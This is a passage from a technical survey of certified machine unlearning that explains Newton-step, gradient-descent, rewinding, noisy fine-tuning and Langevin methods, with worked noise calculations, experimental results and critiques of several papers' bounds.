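The developer has to choose the noise before anyone asks for a deletion. If the entries of b have standard deviation σ, they can hide a total residual of up to σε/c. Each Newton step cancels only the gradient of the newly deleted example and leaves earlier residuals in place, so the total after k deletions may reach k times the bound for one. Deleting the k examples as one batch takes less computation, but the worst-case residual then grows with k² because the method calculates the Hessian only once. When the total exceeds the limit, the developer must retrain on the remaining data with a fresh b.

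With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the budget is about 2.3. At the worst-case residual of 1 calculated above for λ = 0.01, it would cover two deletions. Guo and colleagues therefore compute a tighter bound from the actual data,

γ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹g‖ · ‖XH⁻¹g‖,

where X is the matrix of remaining examples. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst case, though still well above the true residual. Oddly shaped digits needed the largest updates and typical ones the smallest.

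On that task, one removal took 0.04 seconds and retraining took 15.6. A larger test trained a linear classifier on features that a public network extracted from a million photographs of scenes. At ε = 1, the classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. More noise or a stronger penalty allows more removals, but both eventually reduce accuracy.

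The same kind of update can correct part of an example. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, consider a celebrity's home address that has leaked into thousands of posts. They replace the address rather than delete the posts, and base the update on the difference between the gradients of the original and corrected posts. For strongly convex losses, they prove a certificate by including the same random term in the loss. Sharding is a poor fit for such requests because changing as few as 150 records is enough to affect every shard when there are 20.

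Attackers can also use up the budget deliberately, forcing more frequent retraining. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, study users who submit slightly altered data and later ask for its deletion. The attacker keeps the labels and changes the features within a fixed limit to make the computed residual bound as large as possible. In one setting of the 3s-and-8s task, the attack reduced the number of deletions the model handled between retrainings from 132 to about 8. At Guo and colleagues' timings, the average time per deletion would rise from 0.16 to 1.7 seconds.

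On three other datasets, the attack shortened the interval by between 67% and 79%. It barely changed the model's accuracy, so a developer watching only accuracy would not notice it. It also worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set. The certificate still holds, because the algorithm retrains whenever it has to, but the savings in computation disappear. Marchant and colleagues see no easy defence. Rejecting highly influential examples would also reject some honest ones, and making the model less sensitive to individual examples tends to reduce its accuracy.

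### Adding the noise after the step

Sekhari and colleagues train without noise and add noise to the weights after the Newton step. Their certificate therefore needs a bound Δ on the distance between the weights after the step and the retrained weights, instead of a bound on the gradient.

Write the loss as an average over the examples. Let μ be the smallest curvature of the remaining loss, G again the longest gradient of a single example, and M the largest change in the Hessian per unit of distance. Deleting k of n examples moves the minimum by at most kG/(μ(n − k)). A lemma by Zhang, Dong and colleagues limits the error of a Newton step to M/(2μ) times the square of that distance, which gives

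Δ = Mk²G²/(2μ³(n − k)²).

Deleting twice as many examples makes Δ about four times as large, while doubling the dataset cuts it to about a quarter. To hide an error of up to Δ, it is enough to add independent Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

σ ≥ (Δ/ε)√(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

If Δ = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is 4.84 and σ is about 0.48 per weight. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise lowers σ to about 0.37, and tighter estimates of Δ would reduce it further. Over 10,000 weights, a σ of 0.48 gives a noise vector with a length of about 48, much larger than the error of 0.1 that it hides.

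Guo and colleagues' random term also adds noise to the weights, since it moves the minimum by roughly −H⁻¹b. This noise is largest along directions of low curvature, where moving the weights hardly affects the loss. Sekhari and colleagues add equally large noise in every direction.

On the other hand, their method doesn't need the old training data. It stores the Hessian, subtracts the deleted examples' share, and computes the step from the result. For 10,000 weights, the Hessian has 100 million entries, however large the dataset. Storing some such record of the data may be unavoidable. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, the sets {0, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6} both have median 5, but deleting the 6 leaves medians of 2.5 and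 4.5. An algorithm given only the median 5 and the deleted 6 can't determine the new median.

Even a perfect unlearning method can't preserve accuracy under every deletion request. Suppose a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from 1,000 tosses, 500 of them heads. If 200 of the heads are deleted, exact retraining gives an estimate of 300/800, or 0.375. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some learning problems, no certified method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the examples and still guarantee accuracy on new data, even if it stores all the remaining examples.

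Developers use penalties on the absolute size of the weights to push many weights to exactly zero. These penalties have a kink at zero and therefore no Hessian there. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) extends the approach to such penalties but requires a slightly stronger assumption about the rest of the loss.

### When the number of weights grows with the data

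The bounds so far shrink as the dataset grows, provided the minimum curvature per example stays fixed. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, show that this condition fails if the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. Each example supplies curvature in only a few directions, and its share of a fixed total penalty shrinks as 1/n. Substituting λ = Λ/n, with Λ fixed, into Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound gives roughly 4γG²n/Λ², which grows with the dataset.

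Researchers using finer proof methods at first reached conflicting answers about how many Newton steps this setting requires. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, found that removing even a fixed number of examples takes at least two steps, and that more are needed if the number of deletions grows with the dataset. An earlier version, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), covers the case where the number of deletions grows more slowly than the cube root of n. Pandey and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then proved that one step is enough when the number of deletions grows somewhat more slowly than the fourth root of n.

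The disagreement comes from the noise. Zou and colleagues' certificate has no δ, so they use Laplacian noise, which has the exponential density from Guo and colleagues' theorem. A typical Laplacian noise vector has length dΔ/ε, where d is the number of weights. With 10,000 weights, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, its length is 1,000, about twenty times that of the Gaussian noise in the earlier example. A second Newton step shrinks Δ enough to make Laplacian noise practical.

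Pandey and colleagues use Gaussian noise and define unlearning in terms of Gaussian distributions. Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one must be at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from, when both have standard deviation 1 and their centres are ε apart. At ε = 1, the best possible observer in the fair-coin game is right at most 69% of the time. This ε differs from the ε in (ε, δ)-unlearning, so the two can't be compared directly.

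The number of steps also depends on which data the developer has to remove. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) bounds the distance between the original and the retrained weights by (q/μ)π for the usual squared penalty. Here q is the deleted fraction of the data, μ is the strength of the penalty, and π is the length of the gradient on the forget set, including the penalty, at the retrained weights. If the retrained model predicts the deleted examples well, π tends to be small and the weights need little change. This fits the finding that typical digits need smaller updates than atypical ones.

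For the same penalty, their version of Newton's method needs on the order of

M√(qπ/μ) + log(qπ/(μτ))

steps to come within a distance τ of the retrained weights, with π now measured at the original weights. In this formula, M measures how far the loss is from quadratic, and equals 0 for squared error and 1 for logistic regression. Since τ appears only inside the logarithm, high precision is cheap. Plain gradient descent has to multiply a similar logarithm by a factor that grows with the size of the data and shrinks with μ, although each of its steps costs less. Doikov and Koloskova also shape the noise to the data. They add less of it in directions where the retained examples vary a lot, since changes to the weights there would affect the predictions most.

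### Long sequences of deletions

Deletion requests usually arrive one at a time, and each update starts from the imperfect result of the last. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse this for models whose number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, and allow a fixed fraction of all examples to be deleted. Their Newton step uses the gradient of the entire remaining loss, so it corrects errors left over from earlier deletions, which Guo and colleagues' step carries forward. This requires the developer to keep the retained data and go through it at every request.

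The number of steps per deletion depends on whether the developer may keep a hidden, noiseless copy of the model, and on whether the certificate covers each released model separately or the whole sequence of releases. In the table, T is the number of deletions, and the noise levels omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Model kept for the next deletion | Certificate covers | Newton steps | Noise per weight |
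|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden noiseless copy | Each release | 1 | 1/√n |
| Hidden noiseless copy | Whole sequence | 2 | √T/n |
| Released model only | Each release | 2 | 1/n |
| Released model only | Whole sequence | 3 | √T/n |

An observer who sees all T releases can combine them, so certifying the whole sequence takes √T times as much noise for the same error. The second step compensates by reducing the error. Without a hidden copy, each update starts from weights that contain the previous release's noise, and removing that noise takes another step. Shang and colleagues prove that, with their noise levels and error limits, these step counts can't be reduced in the worst case.

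In one test, they deleted 300 of 1,200 synthetic examples from a logistic regression with 300 weights, keeping only the released models and certifying the whole sequence. At the last deletion, the average distance from the retrained weights was about 3,300 times the permitted error at the start, 139 times after one Newton step, and 0.03 times for the weights the algorithm accepted. In a separate test on data with very uneven curvature, gradient descent needed at least 125 times as much computation as the Newton method, though 14 of 3,000 deletions still failed the accuracy check after three Newton steps and needed further optimisation.

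The theorems assume that the order of deletions is fixed in advance. They don't cover people who look at a released model and then decide whether to have their data removed, as many real requesters might.

### What fails for neural networks

Every convex bound above relies on a positive minimum curvature. In a neural network, some directions have almost no curvature and others have negative curvature. If the gradient along a direction is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.0001, the Newton step has length 100. If the curvature is negative, the step goes uphill. The loss also has many minima, so retraining may end up far from the original weights. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that guarantees like theirs could not be achieved for deep networks.

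Zhang, Dong and colleagues obtain a certificate by changing both the training and the step. During training, they keep the length of the weight vector at or below a limit C. When they compute the step, they add λ to the curvature in every direction, with λ larger than the size of any curvature in the original Hessian. The inverse then exists and can't become arbitrarily large. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, the weights after the step are within

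2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min)

of the retrained weights, where λ_min is the smallest curvature. The MC in the numerator comes from the changing curvature, and the λ beside it from the added curvature, which shortens the step. This distance then takes the place of Δ in the noise rule.

The bound is too weak to be very useful. If λ_min is negative, the numerator is larger than λ and the denominator is smaller, so the bound exceeds 2C. But the original and retrained weights both have length at most C, so they can't be more than 2C apart. In the worst case, the theorem guarantees no more for the Newton step than for leaving the weights unchanged. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise rule would require a standard deviation of more than 9.6C on every weight, although the entire weight vector has length at most C. Such noise would destroy the model. Keeping the network usable would require an ε so large that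 the certificate would hardly limit what an observer can infer. Zhang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping ε below 1 is sometimes difficult for deep networks. The step may be far more accurate than the bound, but the certificate has to use the proven bound.

The assumptions are also hard to meet. Many networks, including the standard ResNet-18, contain units whose output has a kink at zero, so the Hessian doesn't exist everywhere, let alone change at a limited rate. The basic theorem assumes that the original and retrained weights are both the best possible within the limit C, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Zhang, Dong and colleagues extend their analysis to training that stops early.

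Computing the step is a smaller obstacle. For a network with 11 million weights, the Hessian would have about 120 trillion entries. Instead of building it, Zhang, Dong and colleagues estimate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian of one randomly chosen retained example. They prove that the total error remains bounded. They also avoid a pass through the retained data to compute its gradient. At a minimum of the full loss, the gradients of the forget set and the retain set cancel, so they can get the retain set's gradient from the smaller forget set.

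Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying removal only from the last, linear layer. If the earlier layers were trained on public data that nobody will ask to delete, the convex theorem applies unchanged. Otherwise, the developer can train those layers with differential privacy and add the two guarantees' ε and δ values. On photographs of house numbers, with ε around 0.1 and support for ten removals, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. Each removal took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took more than an hour and a half.

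## Continuing or rewinding gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent needs no Hessian, and developers already use it for training. Descent-to-Delete, Neel and colleagues' method, starts from the trained weights, runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps on the retain set, and adds Gaussian noise before release. If the loss is strongly convex, each step shrinks the distance to the retrained optimum by a known factor, which determines how much noise the certificate needs.

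### How continued descent earns a certificate

In the one-weight model from the previous section, deleting the 6 should change the trained weight from 3 to 1.5. If the loss is half the average squared distance to the remaining numbers, its gradient is w − 1.5. Each gradient descent step with step size 0.1 therefore multiplies the distance to the optimum by 0.9, reducing it from 1.5 to 1.35, then to 1.215. After 44 steps the distance is about 0.015, or 1% of its initial value.

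With many weights, the factor is at most

ρ = (β − μ)/(β + μ),

where β is the largest curvature, μ is the smallest, and the step size is 2/(β + μ). A factor of 0.9 corresponds to β = 19μ.

Descent also starts close to its target, because deleting one of n examples moves the minimum by at most 2G/(μn), where G is the largest gradient norm of any single example. Neel and colleagues assume that the dataset never shrinks below half its original size, so h = 4G/(μn) bounds the shift from every deletion. If the weights are within a distance e of the old minimum, they are within e + h of the new one, and K steps bring them within ρᴷ(e + h). When ρᴷ = 0.01, the error never exceeds h/99, however many deletions follow. Each round of descent shrinks the errors left by earlier rounds, whereas those errors add up under Guo and colleagues' Newton step.

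The retrained model stops slightly short of the minimum too, so the distance between the two models is at most

Δ = 2hρᴷ/(1 − ρᴷ).

The noise is proportional to Δ, as it was for the Newton step. For G = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, 44 steps at a factor of 0.9 give Δ ≈ 0.00008. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0004 per weight. Another 44 steps would cut the noise to 1% of that.

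The saving in computation is less impressive, because retraining approaches the minimum at the same rate as unlearning and just starts further away. If retraining starts at a distance of 10 from the minimum, the theorem requires 125 steps of retraining or 44 of unlearning. The difference of 81 steps stays the same however small the developer wants the noise to be, and doubling the dataset increases it by only about seven steps.

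These figures assume the developer keeps a hidden noiseless copy of the weights. Without one, a model with 10,000 weights and the same ρ, ε and δ requires about 120 steps for the first deletion and about 123 for the thousandth. The guarantee also covers people who look at released models before deciding whether to request deletion, which Shang and colleagues' theorems do not.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty reduces the noise but moves the minimum further from the original loss's minimum. With the best compromise, doubling the dataset cuts the upper bound on the excess loss by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters for strongly convex losses.

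### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The argument fails when the loss has several minima. An example is the one-weight loss w⁴/4 − w²/2 − cw, where c depends on the data. It has minima near −1 and 1. When c = 0.01, gradient descent from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 ends near 1. If a deletion changes c to −0.01, retraining from 0 ends near −1, but descent from the trained model stays near 1, no matter how many steps it takes.

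Rewinding to an early point in training can solve the problem. After seven steps, the original run has reached only w ≈ 0.0095, just left of the new ridge at 0.01 between the valleys, so descent on the retained data from there still ends near −1. After eight steps, the run has crossed the ridge, and descent from there ends near 1.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) turns this idea into a certified method. The developer trains for T steps and saves the weights K steps before the end. To unlearn, the developer returns to that checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set, and adds Gaussian noise. A developer who didn't save a checkpoint can reconstruct one by working backward, solving for the weights that preceded each step. The solution is unique if the step size is below 1/β, where β is an upper bound on the magnitude of the loss's curvature.

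The proof compares the original run with an imagined retraining run from the same starting weights. Let q be the deleted fraction of the data and s the step size. Before the checkpoint, each step adds at most 2sGq/(1 − q) to the gap between the two paths, because their gradients come from different data. It can also stretch the existing gap by a factor of 1 + sβ/(1 − q). After the checkpoint both runs use the same data, so nothing new is added, but the gap can still grow by a factor of 1 + sβ per step. The final distance is therefore at most

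Δ = (2qG/β) · [(1 + sβ/(1 − q))ᵀ⁻ᴷ − 1] · (1 + sβ)ᴷ.

Rewinding to the start makes Δ zero because it is the same as retraining. The bound doesn't require convexity, but it grows exponentially with the length of training.

That growth matters in practice. Mu and Klabjan trained a small network on 94,449 hospital records to predict whether a patient would stay longer than a week, then removed patients who accounted for about 1% of the data. They used a step size of 0.01 and estimated G at 0.59 and β at 0.21. For 78 full-batch steps, with the last 74% redone, the formula gives a noise level of about 0.013 per weight at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. But the experiment made 78 passes in batches of 2,048 records, or about 3,600 steps. For that many steps the formula gives about 410 per weight, while the main comparisons used 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover batches of this kind, and sampled estimates of G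 and β may be lower than the true limits.

In a larger test, Mu and Klabjan trained a ResNet-18 to classify gender on 32,000 photographs of 100 celebrities, then unlearned the photographs of a few of the celebrities. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The attack in the last column compares each model's outputs with the original model's to identify forgotten photographs.

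| Model | Forgotten photographs | Retained photographs | Test photographs | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.984 | – |
| Retrained | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.810 |
| Fine-tuned, no noise | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.850 |
| Rewound 74%, noise 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.721 |

Fine-tuning barely changed performance on the forgotten photographs, while rewinding lowered it below the retrained model's level. However, the rewound model also did worse on retained and test photographs, which suggests that the noise caused part of the drop. Since the fine-tuned model received no noise, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from rewinding.

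### Stochastic gradient descent

Large models train on small random batches because computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes too much compute. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) extends both methods to this setting. The original run and an imagined retraining run now differ by chance as well as by their data, so the proof pairs their random draws. When the original run draws a forgotten example, which happens with probability q, the retraining run draws a random retained example instead. Otherwise, both runs draw the same example. This pairing doesn't change the distribution of either run, and the certificate depends only on those distributions.

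After the checkpoint, the unlearning and retraining runs use identical batches. The average distance between them at the end is at most

Σ = 2sGq(ρᴷ − ρᵀ)/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is now the most by which one step can multiply an existing gap. For strongly convex losses ρ = √(1 − sμ), provided that s is at most μ/β². For nonconvex losses ρ = 1 + sβ. For convex losses with s at most 2/β, steps never widen an existing gap, and the bound becomes 2sGq(T − K). The algorithm keeps the weights within a bounded region, so that the limit G on the gradients holds. The table shows Σ for a run of 1,000 steps with s = 0.01, G = 1, β = 1, μ = 0.5 and 1% of the data deleted.

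| Steps redone | Strongly convex | Convex | Nonconvex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.18 | 419 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 416 |
| 900 | 0.0019 | 0.02 | 264 |
| 990 | 0.00017 | 0.002 | 40 |

Redoing half the training hardly improves the bound for nonconvex losses. For strongly convex losses, the number of steps needed to reach a given Σ levels off as training gets longer. With the same constants, reaching Σ = 0.001 takes 943 steps after 1,000 training steps, and 1,748 after 10,000 or a million.

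The noise has to cover more than the average distance. Markov's inequality guarantees only that the distance exceeds Σ/δ′ with probability at most δ′, and the certificate's total δ is 2δ′. A δ of 10⁻⁵ therefore multiplies the average by 200,000 before the usual noise rule applies, and at ε = 1 the noise per weight is about a million times Σ. Even in the strongly convex case with 990 of 1,000 steps redone, the noise is more than 160 per weight. Mu and Klabjan describe the increase in noise due to δ as small, which is true only when δ is large.

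They also prove guarantees for a version of rewinding that leaves the weights unbounded. This version assumes that the average squared length of a batch gradient is at most B times the squared length of the full gradient, plus a constant C, instead of assuming a limit on every gradient. It also assumes a known upper limit on the loss at the starting weights. The bounds gain a factor of √(T − K), so the convex bound grows as (T − K)^(3/2).

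For continuing from the trained model, Mu and Klabjan prove a certificate only for strongly convex losses. They make the same assumptions about batch gradients and the starting loss, and require the deleted fraction to be below 1/(6B + 1), which is at most one seventh. Here they can bound the average squared distance:

Σ² = (5C/(Bμ²)) · (rᴷ + 2)rᴷ + 4βsC/μ², with r = 1 − sμ/2.

Bounding the square reduces the multiplier from 1/δ′ to 1/√δ′, or from 200,000 to about 450. But the last term doesn't shrink with more steps, because random batches keep both models moving around the minimum. With C = 0.01 and the constants used above, this term alone keeps Σ at 0.04 or more, which means noise of about 90 per weight. A smaller step size would lower the term, and it disappears if C is zero, as happens when a model can fit every example perfectly. Continuing may also save no steps over retraining if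 the initial weights are close to the optimum, whereas rewinding always takes fewer steps than a full run.

Mu and Klabjan compared continuing and rewinding, both without noise, on hospital records and celebrity photographs. On the hospital records, rewinding moved the weights towards the retrained model and lowered performance on the forgotten records. Continuing moved the weights away from both the original and the retrained model, and improved performance on all the data, including the forgotten records. On the photographs, continuing barely moved the weights, apparently because training had already brought the gradient close to zero. Rewinding lowered performance on the forgotten photographs but brought the weights no closer to the retrained model.

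Rewinding with noise lowered the hospital model's test AUC from 0.740 to 0.717 after redoing 14% of training, and to 0.723 after redoing 35%. The certificate in that test had ε = 10⁷ and δ = 0.2, and an ε that large places no practical limit on what an observer can infer.

### Fine-tuning as a baseline

Plain fine-tuning on the retain set, a baseline in most unlearning papers, is stochastic Descent-to-Delete without the noise. It can be certified if the loss is strongly convex with limited curvature, the forget set is small enough, and the developer takes enough steps and adds the required noise. Because the comparison is with plain retraining, the original model needs the same noise before its release.

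Without noise, fine-tuned weights can't be certified even when they are very close to the retrained ones, as in Guo and colleagues' regression example. With full-batch descent from fixed starting weights, if the set S contains only the fine-tuned weights, the two probabilities in the definition are 1 and 0. Random batches make the results of both fine-tuning and retraining vary, but the theorems rely on the Gaussian noise to make the two distributions overlap.

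For neural networks, adding noise only at the end does not give a certificate, because no theorem here bounds the distance between the weights from continued descent and those from retraining. Capping the length of the weight vector leads to the same destructive noise as it did for the Newton step. Certificates for fine-tuned networks instead come from methods that add noise at every step. The fine-tuned image classifiers that resisted Zhang and colleagues' recovery attacks did not use such noise, so those experiments are the only evidence of how deeply they forgot.

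## Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

For neural networks, the known limits on the distance between unlearned and retrained weights are too loose to be useful. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, impose a limit by shrinking the trained weights. They then fine-tune on the retain set, adding fresh noise at every step, until the starting point hardly affects the result. Their main method works as follows:

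1. If the trained weight vector is longer than C₀, scale it down to length C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained examples. If it is longer than C₁, scale it down to length C₁.
3. Subtract γ times this clipped gradient from the weights, where γ is the step size, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy updates.
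5. Fine-tune on the retain set without clipping or noise to recover accuracy.

The last stage doesn't weaken the certificate. It uses only retained data, so an observer with the noisy weights could carry it out too and would learn nothing more from the result.

### How repeated noise hides the starting point

The proof compares this run with an imagined one that starts from a retrained model and uses the same batches. After the first clipping, the two sets of weights are at most 2C₀ apart. Each clipped gradient has length at most C₁, so one update can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁.

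This holds for any loss function, including losses with kinks, negative curvature or many minima. Clipping prevents the exponential growth of the gap that appeared in the bound for rewinding. The original model can also come from any training algorithm.

The noise hides the gap a little at a time. The proof measures progress with the Rényi divergence, which for two distributions P and Q and an order α > 1 is

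D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Higher orders give more weight to rare outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q. An algorithm performs (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning if the divergence between the unlearned and reference models is at most ε in both directions. As before, this implies (ε′, δ)-unlearning with ε′ = ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

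For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance a apart, the Rényi divergence of order α is αa²/(2σ²). Because the divergence grows with the square of the distance, hiding a gap in small pieces gives a smaller total divergence than hiding it all at once. With σ = 1, hiding a gap of 2 in one step gives a divergence of 2α, while hiding it in 100 pieces of 0.02 gives a total of 0.02α. This is why each noisy step erases more of the starting point, an effect called privacy amplification by iteration. Feldman and colleagues proved it in 2018 for convex losses, and Koloskova and colleagues use clipping to extend it to all losses.

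Over T steps, the noise has to hide the initial gap of up to 2C₀ and up to 2γC₁T of new gap. Dividing the total evenly among the steps gives

D_α ≤ 2α(C₀ + C₁γT)²/(σ²T).

### How much noise the theorem requires

From this bound, Koloskova and colleagues derive a sufficient noise level for (ε, δ)-unlearning:

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁γT)²/(ε²T).

With C₀ = 1, C₁γ = 0.001, T = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives σ² ≈ 1.25, or σ ≈ 1.1 per weight at every step. The table varies only T and C₀.

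| Noisy steps T | σ per step, C₀ = 1 | Accumulated noise per weight, C₀ = 1 | σ per step, C₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 102 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 11 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 112 | 2.0 |

The noise per step is lowest at T = C₀/(C₁γ). Beyond that point, the gap that new gradients might open matters more than the starting gap. A smaller C₀ requires less noise but destroys more of the original model at the start. The accumulated noise never falls below its single-step level, because independent noise adds up in proportion to √T. Spreading the noise over several steps helps only because the gradient steps in between can repair some of the damage.

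Koloskova and colleagues state the formula for any ε below 3 ln(1/δ), which is about 35 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This range is too wide. Substituting the formula into the Rényi bound and converting at the best order gives a proven value of

0.94ε + 0.22ε²/ln(1/δ),

which is at most ε only up to about 0.26 ln(1/δ), or 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The worked case at ε = 1 is therefore sound. At ε = 30, however, a single step with the prescribed noise can leave δ at about 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁵.

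The theorem's reference model is trained on the retain set and then undergoes the same clipping and noisy fine-tuning. Like the other certificates that use an empty deletion request, this one does not guarantee accuracy.

### Shrinking and clipping the weights

Weight decay reduces the noise per step by multiplying the weights by 1 − γλ at every update, which also shrinks the gap between the runs. For γλ between ½ and 1, Koloskova and colleagues prove that it is enough to set

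σ² = (72γλ ln(1/δ)/ε²) · (C₀(1 − γλ)ᵀ + C₁/λ)².

If γλ = 0.5 and C₀, C₁γ, ε and δ are as in the worked case, ten steps need noise of only 0.06 per weight. But each step halves the weights, so only about a thousandth of the original vector remains after ten steps. The accumulated noise on each weight is then about 70 times the length of that remainder, compared with 11 times after 100 steps without weight decay.

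A second variant clips the weights instead of the gradients. After each ordinary gradient step, the developer scales the weight vector down to length C₂ if it is longer, then adds noise. Just before the noise, the two runs are therefore at most 2C₂ apart, no matter what happened earlier. Each step multiplies δ by a factor of at most

θ = Q(ε/r − r/2) − e^ε Q(ε/r + r/2), with r = 2C₂/σ,

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds x. At ε = 1 and σ = 2C₂, θ is 0.127, so six steps bring δ below 10⁻⁵. This takes less noise per step than a single addition, which needs σ ≈ 7.5C₂ for the same certificate. The paper also gives a simplified noise formula for this variant, but it misplaces a factor of ln 1.25 and can prescribe too little noise.

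### Experiments on small networks

Koloskova and colleagues tested both variants on two small networks, one with about 4,000 weights for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one with about 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They removed a random 10% of the data and aimed for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps, and ordinary fine-tuning then used the rest of the compute budget. The table shows how many passes through the data each method needed on CIFAR-10.

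| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then fine-tuning | Gradient clipping | Weight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings were largest at accuracies too low to be useful. In another test, Koloskova and colleagues followed Guo and colleagues in unlearning only the top of a network. They froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images, then trained and unlearned only a new three-layer classifier on top. Gradient clipping reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a much weaker target of ε = 50 and a forget set of 0.5% of the data.

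However, the noise levels the appendix lists for gradient clipping are too low for these certificates. In one MNIST setting, C₀ and C₁γ are both 0.01 and the noisy phase lasts one step, so the two runs can end up 0.04 apart. Noise of about 0.15 per weight is needed to hide that gap at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but the appendix lists 0.028. At that listed level and the same δ, an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives ε ≈ 6.6. The best observer in the fair-coin game could be right 76% of the time, compared with 55% at the required noise level.

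Other settings in the appendix show the same pattern. Their noise levels match those that would make the Rényi bound equal to ε at order 1, where the conversion to (ε, δ) adds an infinite term. The baseline that adds noise once used its full amount of noise, so the comparison favours gradient clipping. These errors affect the experiments but not the Rényi bound itself.

Even the reduced noise leaves little of the original network. Across 4,000 weights, noise of 0.028 per weight has a total length of about 1.8, which is 180 times the limit on the clipped weights. The final training therefore starts from nearly random weights.

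Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, show that this problem is built into the guarantee. The certificate covers every pair of starting points, so it also covers a trained network paired with an untrained one. Let p be the chance that the unlearned model misses some accuracy target when the process starts from the trained network. Starting from the untrained network, the chance is at most

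e^ε p + 2δ.

At ε = 1, if starting from the trained network fails 1% of the time, starting from an untrained one fails at most 2.7% of the time. Running the same steps on an untrained network would then be just as good a way to retrain, so at small ε, a certificate of this kind can't combine reliably high accuracy with a real saving in compute over the fastest retraining. The measured savings may partly reflect the choice of settings, which varied with the compute budget.

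Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the noise makes it harder to scale the method to networks with many weights. They also limit the noisy phase to plain stochastic gradient descent, because optimisers with momentum carry information from earlier steps, which the proof doesn't cover. A stricter target of ε = 0.1 noticeably lowered accuracy for a given compute budget, while relaxing ε from 1 to 10 made little difference.

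### Langevin unlearning

Certified unlearning can retain more of the original model if training limits how much the forget set affects the weights. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to every gradient step from the start of training and keeps the weights within a ball of radius R. Unlearning continues the same process on the updated data, in which another record replaces each deleted one. The name comes from Langevin dynamics, a physics model of particles that move under a force and random jolts.

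With this noise, training converges to a single long-run distribution of weights that depends on the data but not on the starting point, even when the loss has many minima, because the noise eventually moves the weights from one minimum to another. The original and retrained models therefore each have a well-defined distribution, and unlearning moves the original model's distribution towards the retrained model's.

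Let ε₀ be the Rényi divergence at order α between these two distributions. After K unlearning steps, the remaining divergence is at most

ε₀ · exp(−(R₁ + … + R_K)/α),

where each Rₖ is a positive rate that depends on the loss and the noise. Chien and colleagues call this decline "privacy recuperation".

For strongly convex losses, they prove that

ε₀ ≤ 4αS²M²/(mσ²n²).

Here S is the number of replaced records out of n, M is the largest gradient of a single example, and m is the smallest curvature. The noise added at each step has standard deviation σ√(2γ). Suppose that n = 10,000, S = 100, M = 1, m = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and α = 20. The starting divergence is then at most 8. If the largest curvature and the step size are both 1, about 290 steps reduce it to 0.5, which converts to ε ≈ 1.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

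The theorem also covers nonconvex losses with limited curvature, but its guaranteed rate can be extremely small. The rate contains a factor of roughly

exp(−2(R + γM)²/(γσ²)).

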